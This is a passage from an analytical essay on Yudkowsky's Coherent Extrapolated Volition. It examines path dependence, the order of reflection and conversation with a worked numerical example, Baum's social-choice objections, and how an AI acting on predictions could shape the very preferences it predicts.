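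Yudkowsky would probably not be very worried about path dependence. He accepts that different starting points may lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and says this is fine as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". He adds that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might also change the future of humanity. That is a fair point about history, but if the birdsong changes what the extrapolated people want, and what they want determines what is good for actual people, then the birdsong also affects what is good for actual people.

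Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. This gives someone like our present selves a veto, but Yudkowsky is certain that something about even a good future would horrify us. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. The Last Judge would therefore have to tell a moral improvement from a disaster while finding both shocking.

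The Last Judge is more useful for catching disasters than for choosing between paths. If the quiet world and the adventurous world are both tolerable, he will approve whichever he sees. Yudkowsky would let the programmers make about three attempts, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thinks anyone who needs many more should rethink the whole strategy.

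### Separately or together

Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together" is meant to stop the AI from extrapolating each person as if she were alone. People change their minds by talking to each other, and Yudkowsky hopes that this makes them nicer. Muehlhauser and Helm single out the condition as especially vulnerable. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defends the general approach of having a system discover what goals people would, on reflection, want an AI to have, but describes parts of it as underspecified.

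In *CEV*, a discussion of the tension between coherence and extrapolation, one commenter objects that agreement gets harder the further people are extrapolated, because the people we wish we were may differ from each other much more than we do. The commenter adds that growing up together may only hide this difficulty, and would first find the wishes people share and then extrapolate them.

The order of reflection and conversation can matter a lot, as a small example shows. Three people decide how much weight to give liberty over security, from 0 to 1. Two start at 0.60 and the third at 0.10. Reflection moves anyone above 0.5 to 1 and anyone below 0.5 to 0. Conversation moves each person three quarters of the way to the group's average, which starts at about 0.43.

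| Person | Start | Reflects alone | Talks | Talks, then reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Second | 0.60 | 1 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

If the AI extrapolates their views separately and then takes a vote, liberty wins two to one. If it lets them talk first, all three end up choosing security. Averaging their views before extrapolating also favours security, because the average of 0.43 goes to 0.

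The three people are the same in every case, but an AI that looks for strong agreement would find it only when they talk first, and so would be more confident of that answer. Its confidence would be justified if the conversation gave the first two people a good reason to change their minds, but in the example they move only because the third person starts further from the middle than they do.

Extrapolating everyone separately wouldn't avoid the problem, since real people form their values together. A woman who grew up without talking to anyone might not have any recognisable view about liberty. So designers have to decide who talks to whom, and when, before they have any extrapolated wishes to base that decision on.

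### Can the process correct itself?

Yudkowsky hopes that programmers don't have to get such choices exactly right, because their version of CEV is only a starting point, to be used first to work out what process people would want in its place. He also gives this as a reason for the AI to begin with humanity's shared wishes instead of extrapolating each person's separately. A collective process could be replaced by an individual one if people would want that, but he thinks the reverse could never happen, because the separate volitions would have no way to redesign the rules between them.

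Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. He argues that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to find. Designers must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and they can't leave these decisions to the AI. A process can include a way to revise its own rules, but the original rules determine how that happens. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

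That example is also mildly encouraging for Yudkowsky, because the original voters eventually corrected the mistake. But nothing in the rules ensured that they would notice it. Baum mentions children and future generations as other groups that designers might leave out. About a quarter of the people alive are under fifteen. Their parents may look after their interests, but future people could far outnumber us and have nobody in the process who cares about them nearly as much.

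Yudkowsky doesn't really deny this. He admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that different starting processes may settle into different final ones. He and Baum disagree more about how much this should trouble us. If almost every reasonable starting process led to the same result, Baum's three decisions would matter little. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and a process's approval of its own result wouldn't show it, because several different final processes could each approve of their own results.

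### Staying close to actual choices

An AI could avoid much of this by extrapolating less. *CEV-inspired models* asks for formal versions of CEV, even bad ones, because people can improve a bad model, while an undefined one only reflects how they already feel. The writer claims to be able to construct a series of steps leading the writer's own CEV to want the death of the universe, but admits that this is no more credible than a promise that CEV will solve everything. Both outcomes are hard to rule out while the extrapolation path is unspecified.

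In the first model suggested there, the AI starts by calculating what a person would choose in particular situations. The evaluator is more or less the actual person, so her standards have little chance to drift. But someone still has to decide how to describe each situation to her, and the description may change her choice, as it could with the death rate on the climbing route.

People's choices may also be poor evidence of what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women for a few seconds and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred it. One might say that he liked her smile, although he had picked a woman with a solemn face.

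Muehlhauser and Helm suggest an alternative to treating inconsistent choices as random errors around a person's true preferences. They cite research suggesting that the brain has several ways of valuing things, including one that plans ahead using a model of the world and another that repeats whatever worked before. If the planning system is more consistent, and if it is the one a person would endorse on reflection, researchers might be able to infer her values from it alone.

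This would be a good way to discount a bad habit. It would help much less with the woman who prefers the quiet life after a month at the cottage, because she may have planned carefully and still reached a different conclusion than she would have after climbing. Muehlhauser and Helm also report that learning continually adjusts both systems. Researchers reading the planning system would therefore find her values at a certain age, after certain experiences, and would still have to extrapolate them. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whether this leads to a unique set of final values.

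### Is extrapolation only an estimate?

Muehlhauser and Williamson would reply to all these difficulties that CEV only has to estimate what people value. Gwern's point that an evaluator may be allowed to make mistakes gives this reply some support, since when two evaluators disagree, at least one of them may be wrong.

But there has to be something to estimate. Commenting on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky compared the problem with chess. Telling a chess program to make good moves is no use. Once programmers have defined winning, however, the program can search for moves that lead to a win and begin to approximate perfect play, even though it can't calculate every line. The definition of winning doesn't depend on which moves the program considers first.

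If there is an independent fact about what is good for the woman, CEV might be like the chess program. When her extrapolated selves disagreed, the AI could look for evidence about which route had misled her. For example, it might find that people who visit the cottage last are usually tired, and that tired people undervalue adventure.

Yudkowsky himself thinks it unlikely that there is a grand unifying moral theory for people to discover. He says all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer." So the AI is estimating what people would decide after extrapolation.

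The AI can be wrong about the result of an extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines it being 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing with some proposition. If a perfect extrapolation would really show 60 percent, the AI is wrong. Similarly, if the woman would end at 0.375 after climbing and then visiting the cottage, an AI that predicts 0.45 is wrong, and a better model of her would bring its prediction closer.

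A better model wouldn't reduce the difference between 0.375 and 0.625. Suppose each simulation of the woman has a typical random error of 0.1. If the AI runs a hundred independent simulations of each order and averages them, the error in each average falls to about 0.01, but the two averages still differ by about 0.25. If the extrapolated verdict defines what is good for her, neither verdict is an error, so gwern's point about allowing mistakes doesn't help.

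Designers could make one order part of the definition. There would then be a single correct result, which the AI could estimate. But like any theorist who picks an order, they would need a reason for their choice that didn't depend on the result.

The reply works better if the AI has a modest goal. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give humanity emergency first aid, not decide its whole future. The AI would then look for something acceptable across the whole range of extrapolated wishes. An article on the reference website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, similarly proposes that the AI act only to the extent that most extrapolated people would predictably want the same thing. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips.

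If people reject the paperclips regardless of the order in which they learn things, it doesn't matter which order the AI uses. Some cases like this are very important for an AI to get right, but they leave out most of what the woman wanted to know. Her extrapolated selves agree that she shouldn't become paperclips but disagree about where she should live.

Even a modest goal needs some standard for what is acceptable. Baum makes a similar point about the wisdom of crowds. The claim that many people's views give better results than one person's is circular unless the standard of "better" comes from somewhere other than those views. Someone who calls the world that CEV produces a nice place to live also needs a separate standard. She can use her present standards, which are enough to reject a world turned into paperclips, but people using the standards of 1800 would have wrongly rejected a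 world that accepted interracial marriage.

### An AI that changes the people it is meant to serve

Once an AI acts on extrapolated preferences, it also affects what people go on to want. Yudkowsky wants coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to anticipate what people will regret, but he notes that CEV's own output would be one of the main forces shaping their future. In 2004 he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

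Yudkowsky's idea of muddle covers one version of the problem. In the banana case, acting on any prediction the AI makes would make that prediction false, so the AI can tell that something is wrong.

The opposite case is much harder to detect. Suppose the AI predicts that the woman will prefer a quiet life, finds her a cottage and stops showing her pictures of mountains. Six months later, she does prefer it. If the AI had predicted adventure and booked her a guide, she would probably have come to love climbing. Each prediction causes the preference it predicts. She isn't muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, and if the AI checks only whether she is pleased, either choice will look like a success.

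The AI could extrapolate her preferences once, before doing anything, and never update the result. Her later reactions then couldn't confirm a prediction that the AI had brought about, but they also couldn't correct a bad prediction or undo the effects of the order of learning the AI had used. It could instead extrapolate from the preferences she would have had without its help, though this gets harder over time. A woman of sixty who has had such an AI since she was twenty may have few tastes that it didn't influence.

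Yudkowsky would deal with part of this by stopping CEV from arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning. He thinks arguing or explaining itself would harm them, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He also denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. An AI that doesn't argue has one less way to change people's minds. But it could still change the woman's mind by finding her the cottage, and she would find the change harder to notice if the AI never explained why it had found the cottage.
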